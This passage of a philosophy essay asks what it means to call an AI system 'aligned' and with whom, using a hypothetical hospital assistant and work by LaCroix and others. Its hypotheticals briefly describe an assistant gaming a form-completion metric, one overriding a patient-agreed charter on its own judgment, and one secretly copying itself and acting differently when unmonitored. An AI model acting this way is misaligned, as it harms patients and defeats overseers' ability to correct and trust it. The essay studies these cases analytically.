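Improving one axis can make another worse. For example, if the hospital consults more groups, it becomes harder to write one objective that suits them all. Failures can also reinforce each other. LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will occur from past arrests. Arrests partly show where police have already been, so police using the software send more officers to the same areas and make more arrests there, which makes the areas look even more dangerous. The residents know this better than anyone but have the least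 power to correct it.

This is why LaCroix thinks a fair process isn't enough. Suppose everyone at the hospital agrees that the assistant should ask patients on admission who should receive medical news. The developer still has to measure whether it does so, perhaps by counting completed forms, and the assistant may learn to hurry confused patients through the form. If the managers can't see these conversations, they won't find out. LaCroix also doubts that real institutions can be completely fair, because some people always have more power, expertise and information.

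Gabriel and Keeling could accept all of this. They could say that a fair process determines which principles a system should be aligned with, and that a system that doesn't follow those principles isn't aligned with them. LaCroix's argument refutes the claim that a good process makes a system aligned, but fairly chosen principles could still be the right ones to align it with.

LaCroix's account also has problems. He argues that no useful set of "human values" exists because people's values conflict, so there are effectively no preferences that everyone shares. But people with conflicting values can accept the same action, as people who held Candour, Comfort and Kinship all could. He also says that a system with a perfect objective can fail to be aligned because nobody can check its outputs. It seems more accurate to say that such a system may be aligned, but nobody has good reason to believe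 it is.

He also argues that we can't measure how misaligned a system is if its objective is complex enough. A benchmark would need a formal version of the true objective, and anyone who had one could use it to train a better system. This goes too far, because even a simple survey of patients could show which of two assistants served them better, although it wouldn't capture everything that matters.

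Researchers seldom say whose values they have in mind. Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cited at least one of four influential papers on training methods, and closely read the 94 that were mainly about value alignment. Of those 94, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values a system should follow. The team's reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, so the 79% figure is approximate. The sample ends in 2024, and it probably contains more engineering than philosophy because the four starting papers were about training methods.

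The paper's abstract on Google Research's website also questions whether a "fully aligned end state" is possible. Language models are general-purpose and their answers depend partly on chance, so nobody can list every use and output in advance. Even if the hospital's assistant gave a harmful answer in only one of every 10,000 conversations, that would mean about five harmful answers in every 50,000 conversations.

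This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a model is completely aligned, but a weaker reason to think that alignment is impossible. A doctor can't list every case she will face either, and we can still have good reasons to trust her. The argument also matters less to someone who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, since a system with good intentions can still make occasional mistakes.

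### Four systems to judge

Four versions of the hospital's assistant show where the definitions differ.

- *The obedient assistant.* Directors who want every family to keep bad news from patients take over the hospital's board. The assistant does exactly what they want.
- *The mirror.* Most people in the region think foreign workers should wait longest for pain relief. The assistant matches local opinion and recommends this.
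- *The charter-breaker.* Patients, relatives and staff have fairly agreed on a charter, under which the assistant asks patients on admission who should receive medical news. It knows this, but it skips the question and has doctors tell every patient everything.
- *The one-sided expert.* The assistant can accurately explain how any culture approaches dying. But when people ask what to do, it always advises them as an American believer in patient autonomy would.

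| System | Tries to do what its principal wants | Represents the people affected | Follows fairly chosen principles | LaCroix: aligned with whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient assistant | Aligned with the directors | Misaligned | Misaligned, unless a fair process allows this policy | The directors, but not patients who want to know |
| Mirror | Aligned if its principal wants a mirror | Aligned if resemblance is enough, misaligned if it must serve the workers' interests | Misaligned, unless a fair process could approve this treatment | The majority, but not the workers |
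| Charter-breaker | Misaligned if its principal wants it to keep the charter | Depends on whether its conduct still serves patients | Misaligned | People who prefer full disclosure, but not people relying on the charter |
| One-sided expert | Aligned if its principal wants this advice | Accurate about everyone, but its advice represents only some | Depends on what the principles require | People who share its outlook, more than others |

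The obedient assistant is the hardest case for intent alignment. Supporters of intent alignment can say that they use "aligned" to mean something like "loyal", and that a loyal servant can do terrible things for a bad master. This is consistent, but it means that "aligned" isn't always praise. The case is also realistic. Kazeev and Phan say that developers could already train AI, at modest expense, to share the values of a devout religious traditionalist or an official in a one-party state, though they think developers shouldn't.

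The mirror argument is hardest to answer for people who think alignment includes representation. They can reply that representing the foreign workers means acting in their interests, so the argument fails. But the majority could say it has interests too, such as shorter waits for its own relatives. Supporters of this view need a principle of equal treatment to explain why the workers' pain shouldn't count for less, and they can't derive one from a description of what people value.

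The system that breaks the charter might give patients more information, and some would be grateful. But patients could no longer rely on what they had agreed to. For example, a patient who had planned to name his sister to receive his test results would find that nobody had asked him.

We might judge the one-sided expert differently if it were open about its outlook. A Catholic hospital could reasonably offer Catholic advice to people who know they are getting it. This assistant is worse because it understands other outlooks but never uses them to advise the people who hold them, and those people may not realise that it could.

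### Is representation necessary or sufficient?

The subtitle of *From Talk to Triage* calls pluralism necessary but not sufficient for AI alignment. The paper rejects aligning systems with one universal set of values. It recommends finding out which values matter in each setting, then checking a system's values, its behavior, and how far people trust it with decisions.

Representation, in any ordinary sense of the word, isn't sufficient for alignment. The mirror resembles the local population and recommends cruelty. The one-sided expert understands everyone's values very well but doesn't act on that understanding. An assistant could represent all its patients faithfully in conversation while secretly copying itself to computers outside the hospital. Representation comes close to being sufficient only if it is defined to include authority, accountability and acting in people's interests, and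 that definition already includes most of what anyone means by alignment.

Whether alignment requires representing diverse values depends on who the principal is. Intent alignment requires a system to have at least a rough idea of what its principal wants, which needn't involve diverse values if the principal is one person. But if someone claims that an assistant is aligned with all of a hospital's patients, who have different values, the claim can't be true unless the assistant somehow takes account of those differences. This requirement arises because the claim covers all the patients, so a supporter of intent alignment can accept it without changing the definition.

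By definition, alignment neither requires representing diverse values nor is guaranteed by it. Representing them becomes necessary once someone claims that a system is aligned with people who disagree with each other. Even then, the system needn't reproduce everyone's opinions. A charter that patients helped write may account for their differences better than a set of answers that matches a survey.

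### Narrow tools and shared decisions

LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more diverse. He contrasts general-purpose language models with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has a precise goal and directly affects relatively few people, so its developers had little need to ask whose values it should follow.

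Some of the hospital's tools are like this. A program that measures tumours on scans serves people equally well whether they hold Candour, Comfort, Kinship or Protection, because they all want the measurement to be right and disagree only about what to do with it.

But even a tool with a narrow task may have to choose between people. Suppose a program decides which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, and each will die without it. A 70-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and would then live about 10 more years, while a 30-year-old has a 50% chance and would live about 50. The older patient should get the bed if the goal is to save the most lives, but the younger one should get it if the goal is to save the most years of life, because the expected gain is 25 years rather than 8. Nobody can build this program without taking a side on a question that people disagree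 about.

A very general assistant might also have only one person to please, such as a hermit who uses it to write letters, plan meals and discuss philosophy. The most important question is whether a system's decisions bind people who disagree and can't easily opt out. LaCroix can accept this because he treats the diversity of the people affected as separate from a system's generality. Libert and colleagues similarly think pluralism matters especially when AI agents act for several parties at once.

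For a tool with one willing user, it usually makes sense to ask whether it does what the user wants without harming others. A system that sets the managers' disclosure policy must meet a higher standard. Patients need some way to make their values count, such as a part in writing the rules or a right to appeal, before anyone can reasonably call the system aligned with them.

### What depends on the word

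People make decisions based on the word "aligned". According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method, Constitutional AI, is value-aligned. They say nobody had independently evaluated the method. An archive assistant might need only to find documents and describe them accurately. If so, evidence that it does this would have been more useful to the Parliament than a claim about values.

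Developers can say more precisely what their systems are aligned with. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their training had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly. A hospital could say that its assistant follows a charter agreed with its patients in a particular year, and publish how often the assistant breaks it. This would be a more modest claim than alignment with human values, but patients could check it.

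Evaluators also need to know which meaning they are testing. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between the ideals people call alignment. An auditor could therefore test for demographic bias when officials are worried about losing control of a model that can copy itself, or vice versa. Both tests are worth running, but a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. Similarly, a survey of patients wouldn't show whether the hospital's assistant behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, which a test of intent alignment might check.

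Who is to blame when something goes wrong also depends on the definition. If "aligned" means obedient, the developer of the assistant has succeeded, and the directors are to blame for its advice. If it means following fairly chosen principles, the developer may share the blame for selling a system that would carry out whatever policy the board chose. Smart and colleagues repeat a criticism that talk of "misaligned" AI as a danger to humanity helps developers evade accountability by drawing attention to the machine. The criticism doesn't apply to every use of the word, since a system can deceive its developers despite their best efforts, but it is a fair warning about cases like the directors'.

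LaCroix would assign different institutions to each axis. Regulators, review boards and liability law can limit which objectives a system pursues. Audits and incident reports can show outsiders what it does, and public consultation and democratic oversight can change whose interests count. In the case of the obedient assistant, the patients would need the power to overrule the directors. Better training and more transparency wouldn't be enough, because the assistant already does what the directors want and everyone may know that it does.
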